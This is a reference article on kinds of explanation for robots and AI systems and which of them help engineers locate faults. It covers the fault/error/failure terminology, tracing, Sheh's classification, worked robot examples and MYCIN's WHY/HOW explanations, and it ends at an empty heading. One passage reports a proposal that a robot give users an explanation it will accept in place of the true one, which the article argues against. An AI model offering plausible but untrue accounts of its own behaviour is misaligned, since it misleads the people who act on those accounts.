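# Types of explanation for autonomous systems, and which of them locate faults

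## Faults, failures and records of what a system did

An explanation of an autonomous system's behaviour is an account of why a robot, program or AI agent acted as it did when no person was directing each step. People mostly ask for one after something has gone wrong. It can be a list of the operations the system carried out, a path from the failure back to its cause, an argument that the behaviour was reasonable, or a score for how much each input mattered. The roboticist Raymond Sheh, among others, has tried to classify these forms. Only some of them help an engineer find the part that needs fixing, and an explanation that satisfies a customer may be no use to the engineer. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these forms comes from the older study of how computers fail.

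### A robot at an open door

A hypothetical delivery robot is 60 centimetres wide, but its configuration file gives its width as 90 centimetres. It drives up to an open office door with an 80-centimetre gap, stops, and stays there with the parcel.

The *fault* is the defect in the system, here the number in the file. The *error* is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. Here, the navigation program holds the figure 90 in memory and marks the doorway as impassable. The *failure* is the wrong behaviour that someone outside can see, a robot standing still in front of an open door. These distinctions follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which was written to record a minimum consensus among several engineering specialties. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, wording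 that allows for the fact that somebody has to decide what counts as a fault.

Usage varies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which an error can also be a human action, and a fault is the form an error takes in the software. By that definition, the technician who typed 90 made the error. Robotics researchers often keep the older order. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) keep it in *RFM-HRI*, a dataset of medical robot failures, and extend "failure" to cover manners, so a robot that interrupts someone has failed, as has one that bumps into a wall.

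The door example is invented, but developers meet this kind of fault in practice. Many of them build on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which a robot's software runs as separate programs, or nodes, that send each other messages. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl, 2024) started from 67,189 questions on a ROS help forum and analysed 228 in detail. It sorted the configuration mistakes into 12 categories and 50 subcategories, and found that existing detection techniques missed 27 of the kinds. One kind is a wrong parameter value. A worse one is a correct value under a misspelt name, because the node never finds the value and uses a default, possibly without any warning. The delivery robot could stop at the door for this reason even if its true width were in the file.

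### Why the failure appears far from the fault

The wrong width in the file has no effect while the robot is switched off. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. It becomes active when it produces an error, which here happens at start-up, when the navigation program reads the file. Nobody notices the error until the robot reaches its first narrow door. Before then, the robot can cross the lobby and the wide corridors all morning with the wrong width in memory, because a 30-centimetre difference affects no decision there. Many errors never affect a system's outward behaviour, because later computation overwrites them or never uses them.

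When one component passes a wrong result to another, Avižienis and colleagues treat the first component's failure as an external fault for the second. For example, if the planner returns no route, the motor controller correctly sends no power to the wheels. An engineer who starts at the wheels, where the failure appears, will find that the motor, battery and controller all work properly.

A fault and the failure it causes can also be separated in time. In *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software*, Katz, Timperley and Le Goues (2022) planted a fault in ArduPilot, a popular open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles. The code for a command that changes altitude wrote data past the end of its allotted memory. This had no visible effect until a different command, for setting down a payload, read the corrupted memory. Anyone debugging that failure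 would naturally look at the payload code first, but the fault was in the altitude code.

In a machine that moves, an error also changes what the sensors detect next. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot whose camera mount shifts in a collision. An obstacle now appears farther from the robot's path than it is, so the planner leaves too little clearance. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, and later planning uses the old, wrong estimate. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate may also approve the route. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) regard this loop between vehicle and surroundings as a key difficulty, because a self-driving system's modules often run hundreds or thousands of times in a single test scenario. Their search for research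 on debugging such systems ended with 15 papers.

Programmers struggled to trace symptoms to distant causes long before robots made the problem worse. For *"My hairiest bug" war stories*, Eisenstadt asked professionals online in 1992 about the bugs that had given them the most trouble. The largest group, 15 of the 51 cases he tallied, were difficult because of a large gap between cause and symptom. People volunteered these stories because they were memorable, so the share describes hard bugs, not everyday ones. One contributor's program worked properly only on Wednesdays. A system routine wrote the name of the day into 12 bytes of memory where the programmer had set aside 8, and the surplus overwrote a stored "y" that the program compared with the user's answers. The surplus was all blanks except on Wednesdays, when the ninth letter of the day's name put a "y" back in the right place.

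### Traces, and how instrumentation produces them

A *trace* is a time-ordered record of what a system did and the states it passed through. *Instrumentation* is extra code added to a system to record a trace. Its simplest form is a print statement, a line that writes out a value whenever execution reaches it. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) lists the drawbacks of print statements: they can badly distort a program's timing, they can make parallel parts of the program wait for each other, and the engineer must edit and recompile the software each time she wants to know something different.

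Purpose-built tracing adds less overhead. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) puts tracepoints, which are small function calls, in the core code of ROS 2, the framework's second version. Each time a tracepoint runs, it records an event with the time and a few details. Facts that don't change, such as which node owns a message channel, are recorded once at start-up. Later events carry only an identifier that links back to those facts, which keeps each event small. With every tracepoint switched on, messages took on average 0.0033 milliseconds longer to arrive.

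Bédard and colleagues also used such a record to find the cause of a delay in a simulated self-driving system. A routine that should have run every 100 milliseconds once ran after 107.8. The ROS events showed the delay but not its cause. When the researchers added events from the computer's operating system to the same timeline, they saw that the routine's thread had waited 9.9 milliseconds for a free processor while other programs competed for the same hardware.

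Volume is the most obvious limit on recording what a system did. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, mapped the state of a widely used compiler at one moment of its run and counted 42,991 variables and 44,290 references among them. A full run goes through millions to billions of such states, so nobody records them all, and a complete record would be too long to read.

Recording also takes time, which can change how a robot behaves. Katz and colleagues measured tools that monitor a program's low-level operations as it runs, and found that they slowed a simple Linux command by a factor of 186 to 404. Robot software tolerated the slowdown far better, because its components spend much of their time waiting for each other. But ArduPilot aborts if certain events miss their time window, so heavy instrumentation can itself cause a robot to fail. In 12 of Eisenstadt's 51 cases,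 the bug made debugging tools unusable or unhelpful, sometimes because it disappeared when the programmer switched them on.

Recording a system's messages can cause some of them to be lost. A standard ROS 2 recorder has to subscribe to the messages it records, so the sender transmits an extra copy. *ros2probe* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the network was full, tools of this kind made the intended recipient lose 38.5% of its messages. The recorder and the recipient also lose different messages, since each gets its own copy, and the losses in the log were statistically independent of the recipient's. An engineer therefore can't use such a log to tell which messages the recipient lost. The paper's own tool reads packets off the network without subscribing, and it caused the recipient no losses.

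In *On the Effect of Instrumentation on Test Flakiness*, Rasheed, Dietrich and Tahir (2023) tried common kinds of instrumentation on nine Java programs and found that it only rarely made test results erratic. That is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for machines that must meet deadlines. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) seems right that the overhead is sometimes close to zero but depends on the workload and on how the compiler lays out the code, so measurements on an instrumented version cannot show in advance how the ordinary version will behave.

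In the office door example, the most important limit is simply that a record holds only what somebody chose to record before anything went wrong. ROS's usual recorder keeps only the messages that nodes send each other. It might hold the camera images, the destination and the planner's "no route" result, but not the width, because the planner reads the width from a file and never sends it. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for logs that include parameter values over time alongside the sensor recordings, which would include the width. Missing data is also a problem outside robotics. *Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity* (Sruthi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) broke down 93 developers' accounts of failures in large cloud systems into about 19 debugging steps each. Existing monitoring tools already contained 96% of the checks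 that the developers used to spot something abnormal. The main obstacle was getting data specific to the system in question.

### Four uses of an explanation

The engineer is only one of the people interested in the stopped robot. She wants to *locate the fault*, so the explanation she needs is "the file gives the width as 90 and the robot measures 60".

The office worker waiting for the parcel wants to *recover from the failure*. The explanation "The robot cannot pass; please open the other half of the door" gets the delivery moving but leaves the error in the file. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) serves this aim by pairing each cause of failure with an action a person can take to resolve it. Shaw and colleagues similarly distinguish healing, which returns a running system to a correct state, from repair, which changes the code so that the fault does not recur.

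A building manager would rather *predict future behaviour*. The rule "the robot stops at any door narrower than about 90 centimetres" is accurate and helps her plan routes. She could learn it by watching the robot for a week, without knowing that it has a configuration file.

The company that sells the robot may want to *persuade a user to accept a decision*. It could say that the robot "stops whenever clearance is in doubt, to protect passers-by", which might be true as a statement of policy. People may well accept this explanation, but it doesn't locate the fault, and the robot will keep stopping at doors it could pass through.

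*Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) similarly classifies explanations by situation. Explanations for debugging are given to experts after the run and concern one particular case. Explanations during use are given to ordinary users and may aim to clarify, instruct or convince. In one of the paper's scenarios, a robot vacuum cleaner spins in place because its bumper needs refitting. Its owner wants a clean kitchen floor, so a hint that gets the machine going again is enough. A single explanation can serve several of these purposes, but evidence that it serves one is not evidence that it serves another. If nine in ten office workers get their parcel after reading the robot's message, the experiment has measured recovery, but not whether the message would have led anyone to the file containing the fault.

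### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually produced the behaviour. Suppose the robot's software instead reports that glare from the glass door confused the depth camera. The engineer has seen glass cause trouble before, so she cleans the lens, recalibrates the camera and perhaps replaces it. The next morning the robot stops at a wooden door of the same width. She would have been better off with no explanation, because this one led her to blame the wrong component. In six of Eisenstadt's cases, the bug was hard to find because the programmer had made a similar mistake, either assuming something false or blaming the wrong thing.

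Zeller gives the test that separates the two accounts. Watching a run, however closely, can only suggest causes. To show that something caused the failure, an engineer has to change it, run the system again and see the failure disappear. If the engineer changes the 90 to 60 and sends the robot back to the glass door, it drives through. If the engineer instead shades the glass and leaves the file alone, the robot stops as before. The test requires repeating the run with everything else unchanged, which is easy enough for many programs but much harder for a robot in a corridor where people come and go.

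Widening the doorway to a metre would also make the failure disappear, so by the same test the doorway's width is a cause too, but it isn't a fault, because nothing is wrong with the doorway. Calling the number in the file a fault requires a standard of what is correct, and here a tape measure provides one. Where there is no formal specification, Zeller writes, "there are no errors, only surprises", and people have to judge which surprises they mind.

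Even a faithful explanation may not identify the fault. "The robot stopped because the planner found no route" can be true and still lead the engineer to a planner whose code is sound. She needs an accurate account that traces the stop back to the fault that caused it.

Four questions therefore apply to any explanation of a failure. The first is whether it explains this one stop or how the robot behaves at doors in general. The second is whether it comes from a trace, the decision process itself, or a reconstruction that someone made afterwards. The third is who it is for, and the fourth is whether it helped anyone find the fault. A satisfied user or a delivered parcel does not mean that anyone found the fault. The fault also does not have to be repaired to count as found. The engineer who has found the 90 has located the fault, even if she still has to check whether another part of the robot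 depends on that number before she changes it.

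## Raymond Sheh's classification of robot explanations

Raymond Sheh, then at Curtin University, published two short papers in 2017 on robots that explain their actions. *Why did you do that?* (Sheh, 2017) outlines techniques, from early expert systems onwards, that could give a robot the knowledge it needs to explain itself. It illustrates them with a robot learning to drive over rough terrain, in simulation and in reality. *Different XAI for different HRI* (Sheh, 2017) sorts explanations into categories, so that designers can match what a user needs to know with what a technique can provide. (XAI stands for explainable AI, and HRI for human-robot interaction.) These categories mostly concern where an explanation comes from and what it covers. A worked example makes it easier to judge whether a given type would lead an engineer to a fault.

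### Rules learned from a driver

Sheh had earlier worked with colleagues at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) on rough-terrain robots, using a method called behavioural cloning. UNSW's *Behavioural Cloning* describes how a person performs a skilled task while a computer logs each action and the situation that prompted it. A learning program then turns the log into rules that reproduce the skill. Researchers had already used the method for flight simulators and container cranes.

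The rules can take the form of a decision tree, a series of tests that a computer follows until it reaches an action. Sheh argued that decision trees are particularly well suited to explanation. The tests that select an action can be read directly from the tree and given as the explanation. Sheh also pointed out that a robot can explain more than the tree's structure if it has information about how the training data was produced. Later, in *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues brought decision trees into deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns a task from rewards.

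### The five types

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020), a review of about 350 articles, defines the five types. *A Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sridharan and Meadows, 2019) lists the same five under Sheh's name.

A *teaching* explanation tells people about concepts the robot has learned, for example that walls limit where it can go. An *introspective tracing* explanation aims to find the cause of a fault and a way to fix it. An *introspective informative* explanation also draws on the robot's reasoning, but is meant to help people work with the robot. A *post-hoc* explanation accounts for a decision without necessarily following the reasoning that led to it. An *execution* explanation does the same for how the robot carried out the decision.

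Vilone and Longo use the same example for post-hoc and execution explanations. In the example, a robot describes the path it plans to take from A to B and all the movements it must make. It may mention features of its surroundings that it took into account, but it doesn't mention the other paths it considered or why it rejected them.

The list mixes several criteria. Tracing and informative explanations have the same source but different purposes, while teaching explanations differ from the rest in subject matter and could have any source. Only the definition of introspective tracing mentions finding faults. That definition states the aim but not what the explanation must contain, which an engineer building one still has to work out.

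### A wrong label in the training data

Take a hypothetical tracked robot that crosses rubble. It measures its own sideways tilt and the height of the next step, and it has learned four rules from a person's driving:

1. If the robot is tilting sideways by more than 25 degrees, reverse.
2. Otherwise, if the step ahead is higher than 18 centimetres, go around it.
3. Otherwise, if the step is higher than 6 centimetres, climb it slowly.
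4. Otherwise, drive on at normal speed.

The robot can safely climb steps of up to about 12 centimetres, so the 18 in rule 2 is wrong. It comes from a mistake in the training data. In most training runs, the driver climbed steps of up to 10 centimetres and steered around steps of 20 or more. Only run 14 had steps in between, of 14 and 16 centimetres. The driver steered around both, but a technician labelled the whole run "climb".

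The learning program sets its threshold halfway between the highest step labeled "climb" and the lowest labeled "go around". With correct labels, those would be 10 and 14, giving a threshold of 12. The wrong label makes them 16 and 20, so the threshold is 18.

One day the robot comes to a 15-centimetre timber step, tries to climb it and topples over backwards. The fall is the failure. The error is the robot's internal verdict that it can climb the step, and the fault is the number 18. The wrong label caused the fault, but it sits in a training log that the robot may not even carry. Each of the five types would give a different account of the fall:

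| Type | Explanation of the fall | What an engineer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | "I climb steps between 6 and 18 centimetres and go around higher ones." | The threshold is too high, provided she knows that the robot's limit is 12 |
| Introspective tracing | "My tilt was 4 degrees, so rule 1 did not apply. The step was 15 centimetres, which is below the 18 in rule 2, so I went on to rule 3 and climbed. The 18 depends on run 14, which has the label 'climb'." | Which number is wrong and where it came from |
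| Introspective informative | "I climbed because the step was low enough for me to climb." | The robot misjudged the step |
| Post-hoc | "The robot climbs timber steps and goes around concrete ones." | Nothing about the actual cause |
| Execution | "Raised front flippers. Drove forward at 0.1 metres per second for 3 seconds. Pitched to 60 degrees. Cut motors." | When the robot began to topple |

The post-hoc explanation comes from a second program that observed the robot's runs in a test yard, where the low steps happened to be timber and the high ones concrete. The explanation fits all of those runs. But the robot's decision tree has no input for a step's material, so material cannot have affected the decision.

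The teaching explanation is more useful for finding the fault than its definition suggests. It doesn't mention the fall, but an engineer with the robot's specifications could spot the fault in it immediately because the tree is so small. If the robot had 400 rules, a full description of what it had learned would leave her with 400 numbers to check, and she would want the trace to see which ones the robot used before it fell.

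The tracing explanation can go back only as far as the company's records. If the company deleted the training logs, the explanation ends at the number 18. The engineer has still located the fault and could change the 18 to a 12 by hand, but the 18 will return the next time somebody retrains the tree from a backup of the same data.

### Source, depth and scope

Sheh and a colleague, Isaac Monteath, reworked the classification in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, which they wrote in 2018 and posted online in February 2026. The paper replaces the list of types with three dimensions, so each explanation gets three labels.

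*Source* is where the information in the explanation came from. An explanation is introspective if its information came from the process that produced the decision and kept its symbolic meaning. It is post-hoc if the information came from another system, or from an observer with no special knowledge of the decision. Sheh and Monteath compare post-hoc explanation to fitting a curve to a single data point. Infinitely many functions pass through the point, and infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, but only one matches how the system decided. A post-hoc explanation may also hold only near the decisions used to build it, and in general nobody can know where it goes wrong without trying more cases.

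Some researchers use an intermediate source, generating explanations for a neural network from information inside the network. Sheh and Monteath call some of these explanations partially introspective because they may use the same intermediate representations as the decision but are not guaranteed to result from the same operation of the network.

*Depth* is how much of the system the explanation covers. The shallowest explanations identify only the attributes that mattered, as a saliency map does by highlighting parts of an image. For the rubble robot, this would be "the height of the step and my tilt". An explanation of attribute use adds how they mattered: "15 is below 18, so I did not go around." A model explanation also covers how the system came to have that rule, which in this case means tracing the rule to run 14.

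Sheh and Monteath consider model explanations neglected and give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know what in the image caused the error. They would also want to know what in the system's training caused it, because that may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake. In the rubble robot's case, an engineer who has found the wrong label would check everything else the learning program took from run 14. If she had only the 18, she would know to worry only about steps between 12 and 18 centimetres.

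*Scope* is whether an explanation concerns a particular decision (or group of decisions) or aims to teach people about the system more generally. Teaching can still start from a particular case. Sheh and Monteath suggest asking how much an attribute would have to change to alter the decision. The rubble robot's answer would be "just over 3 centimetres", which places the boundary at 18 centimetres and reveals the fault to anyone who knows the robot's limit.

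The dimensions can combine in unexpected ways. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks a service robot why it went the long way around a building, and it replies that Fred told it to go that way last week. Sheh and Monteath count this as a model explanation because it refers to how the robot acquired the behaviour. They say the explanation's source could also be post-hoc, if the robot reconstructed it from stored experience.

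Separating the dimensions removes the mixture of criteria in the 2017 list, but it also leaves out the purpose of an explanation. Introspective tracing and introspective informative explanations now have the same source, and no label is specific to explanations that find faults. The nearest equivalent is an introspective explanation of one decision that goes as deep as the model, as in the tracing row of the table.

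### Terms that change meaning

The 2018 paper and Vilone and Longo's review use the word "execution" with different meanings. In the review, an execution explanation is a list of movements. *Why did the Robot do That?* gives an example in which a robot recounts its trip from room 3201 to room 7416 by way of a corridor, an elevator, a bridge and a kitchen. The account gives no reason for any of these movements. The project's question was whether knowing the path would help people trust the robot.

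Sheh and Monteath use "execution" for a dump of the computer's memory at every instruction, or a printout of all the weights and activations in a neural network. They treat this as the limiting case of an introspective explanation. It comes from the decision process, but it is too long and obscure to use for all but the most trivial problems. Execution in this sense is therefore introspective, while in the other sense it is post-hoc. A memory dump of the rubble robot would contain the number 18 somewhere, but a list of its flipper and motor movements would not. In the rest of this reference, an execution explanation is an account of the operations a system carried out, without the reasons for them.

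The term "justification" causes more confusion. Builders of medical expert systems used it for an account of why a conclusion was medically sound, and in ordinary English it also implies a defence. Sheh and Monteath use it only to indicate scope. In their sense, a justification explains a particular decision, whether or not the decision was good. "I climbed because of a threshold that came from a wrongly labelled run" is therefore a justification, even though it admits an error. A teaching explanation could consist entirely of arguments for the robot's general policy and still not count as one.

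The paper also mixes up scope and depth in a way that could mislead someone using it to write requirements. Its section on forensic and compliance applications, such as self-driving cars, calls for "a Scope of Model" and then treats justification and teaching as kinds of depth. By the paper's own definitions, model is a depth, and justification and teaching are scopes. It is fairly clear that the section means investigators need introspective explanations that go as deep as the model, sometimes for a single decision and sometimes for the system's behaviour in general.

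### When a readable tree is uninformative

Sheh and Monteath warn that being able to trace a model's path from data to decision doesn't make the model usefully explainable. Their example is a concept in two dimensions whose boundary is the line y = x. Suppose a different robot can climb a step whenever its run-up is longer than the step is high. A person can state that rule in one sentence, but a decision tree that tests one measurement at a time has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, because each test draws a vertical or horizontal line on the graph.

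The number of rules grows quickly. If cases are spread evenly over a square and the staircase has *k* equal treads centred on the diagonal, the tree gets 1/(4*k*) of the cases wrong. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 treads. Each tread needs one rule for the cases above it and another for those below, so the tree has 50 rules for a concept that needed one comparison.

Suppose that this robot falls too, and that both measurements run from 0 to 1. The trace might read "run-up between 0.40 and 0.44, height below 0.42, therefore climb". The trace is faithful, but 0.42 is just where the eleventh tread ended up, not a limit of the robot or a property of the step. The engineer could compare the 18 in the smaller tree with a known climbing limit, but she has nothing to compare 0.42 with. She could detect a badly misplaced tread only if she already suspected that the treads were meant to follow a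 diagonal.

Sheh and Monteath conclude that such a tree supports neither introspective nor teaching explanations for these attributes. This makes the word "introspective" harder to apply, because it now depends on what a person can understand as well as on where the information came from. A tree of four rules qualifies and one of 50 apparently doesn't, but the paper gives no way to tell where the cutoff lies. It seems better to judge the two separately and call the explanation introspective but uninformative.

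The people who developed behavioural cloning knew of this difficulty. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, write that the early clones were "brittle and difficult to understand". One possible remedy is to let each test combine several measurements. For example, the single test "is the run-up minus the height greater than zero?" captures the whole diagonal. *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* tried both kinds of tree as controllers, along with rules written in logic, to make controllers that were robust and that people could follow. A combined test is easy to read when it subtracts one length from another, but it would be harder to read if it added 0.7 times the tilt to 1.3 times the speed.

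### Does fault correction need an introspective explanation?

According to Sheh and Monteath, anyone correcting a fault must know whether an explanation is introspective or post-hoc, because a post-hoc explanation may fit the behaviour but have little to do with the fault. For example, an engineer who mistook the timber explanation for an introspective one might spend a day looking for the part of the software that recognises wood.

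Some post-hoc explanations are much better than that. Sheh and Monteath acknowledge that an observer can find decision boundaries by sampling. An engineer who had not examined the tree could test the robot, on a safety line, on steps of 10 centimetres, 11, 12 and so on. She would see it start to go around them just above 18 centimetres and know that the boundary was in the wrong place.

She would not know why. If the threshold were a correct 12 but the height sensor read a third too low, an 18-centimetre step would register as 12, and the robot would switch at exactly the same height. The fault would be in the sensor, and lowering the threshold would only compensate for it. She could tell the two faults apart by testing low steps as well, since a bad sensor would also shift the start of slow climbing from 6 centimetres to 9, and a bad threshold would not. But she would have to think of the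 sensor first. A trace from inside the robot gives the measured height next to the threshold. For a 15-centimetre step, it would show either 15 and 18 or 10 and 12, and she could find out which number was wrong by measuring the step with a tape measure.

*Generating high-quality explanations for navigation in partially-revealed environments* (2021) shows the same advantage in navigation. A robot looking for an unseen goal heads through a classroom, and a person asks why it did not follow the hallway. The robot answers from its own decision process, by working out which beliefs would have changed its choice. It would have taken the hallway if it had given the classroom a 10% chance of leading to the goal instead of 90%, and the hallway a 95% chance instead of 75%. The 90% is far too high, so the engineer knows to look at the part of the robot that makes predictions. The answer doesn't show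 what in that part's training produced the 90%, so in Sheh and Monteath's terms it explains the use of the attributes but not the model.

*XAI-N* (2021) looks at first like a counterexample. It trained a robot's navigation policy with deep reinforcement learning, then extracted a decision tree that imitated the policy. The robot sometimes froze or oscillated among pedestrians, and the researchers reduced these problems by analysing and editing the tree, without retraining. The tree is a post-hoc explanation of the original network, yet it helped them improve the robot.

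The robot stopped freezing because the edited tree replaced the network as its controller. The tree only approximates the network, but it describes the new controller exactly because it is that controller. If the researchers had made the same edits and left the network in control, the robot would have kept freezing. They repaired the behaviour without having to find which part of the network caused it. The project supports Sheh and Monteath's claim in one respect, because it shows that an engineer has to know which system an explanation describes before changing anything.

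The depth of an explanation matters to the engineer as much as its source. "The height of the step mattered" is an introspective explanation of the rubble robot's fall, but she would learn almost nothing from it. If she had to choose between that explanation and the results of the sampling test, she should choose the test results, even though they are post-hoc.

Correcting the fault also raises questions that the three dimensions do not address, and Sheh and Monteath leave the "repairable" system to later work. They suggest that retraining on the cases the system got wrong may sometimes be acceptable. In other cases, people may need proof that all similar errors are gone and that the system still does correctly what it did correctly before. Relabelling run 14 and retraining should bring rule 2 down to 12 centimetres, but the engineer would still want to check that the other three rules had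 not changed.

Sheh and Monteath are less strict about explanations for ordinary users. When a service robot does something surprising, they think it may be better to give an explanation that the person will understand or accept, rather than the true one, as long as it is plausible wherever people are likely to see the behaviour. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz disagree, calling post-hoc rationalisations "highly problematic" for social robots, which share spaces with people.

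Arnold and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least for users who will act on an explanation. An operator who accepts that the rubble robot climbs timber and avoids concrete may well send it up the next timber step. That explanation was plausible everywhere in the test yard, but acting on it would help cause a second fall.

### Recording where an explanation comes from

Sheh and Monteath note that a user may be unable to tell an introspective explanation from a post-hoc one. The operator in the last example could not have known that the remark about timber came from a separate program. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) presents a short form on which an assessor can record this kind of information about a system, or a buyer can specify what a system should provide.

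Veracity is the entry closest to Sheh and Monteath's "source". The assessor rates the reliability of a system's explanations as high or low and notes the steps the developers took to ensure it. Explanations can get a high rating if they come directly from the module that made the decisions, or from a log of what the system did and the factors it considered. If they come from a proxy, a second model that stands in for the first, the developers have to try to keep the two in agreement and test whether they succeeded.

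Winikoff and colleagues also describe how to detect an unreliable explanation by experiment. Without needing to see the system's code, the assessor looks for two situations in which the system behaves differently and checks whether the explanation for one of them mentions only features that both share. For example, the rubble robot climbs a 15-centimetre timber step but goes around a 20-centimetre timber step. "Because it is timber" applies equally to both steps, so it cannot explain the difference.

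The form divides explanations by scope into local ones, about a specific run, and global ones, about how the system works and how well. For local explanations, the assessor ticks the kinds of question the system can answer, including "why?", "why not?" and "what if?". Asking the rubble robot what it would do at a 13-centimetre step would be enough to reveal its threshold.

The form has no direct equivalent of depth. It has boxes for the concepts that explanations use, such as features, beliefs and goals, and for whether the training data is available. An accompanying checklist covers the data's source and preparation. The makers of the rubble robot could honestly tick all of these even with the wrong label still in run 14. Having the data helps an engineer who already suspects it, but the engineer would still lack an explanation that connects a particular fall to a particular run.

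Winikoff and colleagues filled in the form for six systems. ChatGPT, which they asked to recommend activities for visitors to a city, could answer a wide range of questions about its suggestions. But they found no information on whether its answers reflected its reasons, so its explanations could not be relied on. A planner for a mobile service robot keeps a log of what it did and why. The log makes reliable explanations possible, but the developers have to put them together by hand. The planner's log is more useful for finding a fault, although a customer would much prefer to talk to ChatGPT.

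One of the six systems used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to act together. Winikoff and colleagues judged its explanations reliable because they came directly from the model that controlled the agents. However, the explanations described the paths the agents were likely to take, not what happened in a particular run, so an engineer investigating one failed rescue would also need a record of that rescue.

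So far only its creators have used the form, and they acknowledge that other people need to try it. An explanation can also rate highly for veracity without being complete. For example, the delivery robot's "no route" would get a high rating because it is read straight from the robot's log.

The last of the six systems, for scheduling taxis, combines a planner with deep reinforcement learning. Winikoff and colleagues recommend a single form with notes on which answers apply to which part. The planner records enough for developers to construct reliable explanations of its plans, but the deep-learning module that carries out the individual actions provides no explanations. If a taxi executed a sensible plan badly, the form would show an investigator that no explanation of the execution was available.

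## Medical expert systems: reasoning traces and justifications

The distinction between tracing a decision and justifying it comes from the medical expert systems of the 1970s. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, worked out which organisms were probably causing a serious infection and recommended drugs to physicians. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group realised that physicians could also use the printout if it were in English. Randall Davis then expanded the command, renamed it WHY, and added another called HOW.

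### WHY and HOW

MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by looking for rules that could settle it. If a rule depended on something unknown, finding that out became a new goal. This continued until MYCIN reached a fact it could get only by asking the physician. Each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number showing how strongly the rule's conditions supported it.

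In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, or family. It has already established that the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level in its reasoning and replies that Rule 003 uses the category to identify the organism.

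HOW goes down the chain instead. Asked how it established that the organism was facultative, MYCIN cites Rule 027. Asked about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. The chain ends there, so if the gram stain is wrong, the physician or the laboratory made the mistake.

Both commands read from a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. For every goal, the tree lists the rules MYCIN tried, whether each succeeded and, if not, the condition that made it fail. MYCIN could therefore also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, which is often what someone looking for a fault needs to know. But the physician still had to decide which branch of the tree to follow.

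### From a wrong organism to a missing rule

WHY and HOW were part of TEIRESIAS, Davis's thesis project, which could also lead the search itself. He built it so that a medical expert could correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, reproduces a session from December 1975. MYCIN has named two probable organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two others, a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus*, are missing. TEIRESIAS starts from the organism that should not be there:

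1. *Pseudomonas* came from Rule 184, which applies to a gram-negative, facultative rod whose category is unknown. The expert approves the rule but says that it should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have known the category. It was Enterobacteriaceae.
2. TEIRESIAS displays two rules that could have established that category, and marks the condition that stopped each. One needed the gram stain to be unknown, and the other needed the infection to have come from a hospital. The expert approves both rules and agrees that neither should have applied.
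3. If the existing rules are all correct and none of them gives the category, a rule must be missing. TEIRESIAS asks for one that would conclude Enterobacteriaceae for this patient.

The expert types a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS compares it with existing rules on the subject, most of which also mention where the organism entered the body, and suggests adding that condition. The finished Rule 383 covers blood infections in which the culture came from a normally sterile site and the organism entered through the gut. TEIRESIAS then reruns the consultation with the stored answers. *Pseudomonas* disappears from the results because Rule 184 no longer applies, and the two missing organisms appear because another rule, which depends on the category, can now identify them.

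The missing rule was the fault, the unknown category was the error, and the wrong list of organisms was the failure. TEIRESIAS traced the failure back to the fault by prompting the expert at each step to say whether a particular rule was right and whether it should have applied, so the expert never had to review MYCIN's rules in general.

The rerun changed only one thing, as Zeller recommends, so it is good evidence that a missing category caused the failure. It is much weaker evidence that Rule 383 is medically sound, because even a rule that put every organism in the Enterobacteriaceae would presumably have passed.

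Davis says openly that the session is a demonstration. He created the fault by deleting an existing rule, which he chose because it would show many of the program's features. The log lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of the new rule, so the person who found the fault was apparently the one who had planted it. The session doesn't show how often a physician would find an unfamiliar fault this way.

TEIRESIAS also relied on the expert for every judgement about what was correct. It assumed that the inference engine, the part of MYCIN that applies the rules, was free of bugs. An expert who thought a conclusion was wrong but found no fault in the reasoning could say so only as a last resort.

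### What the rules left out

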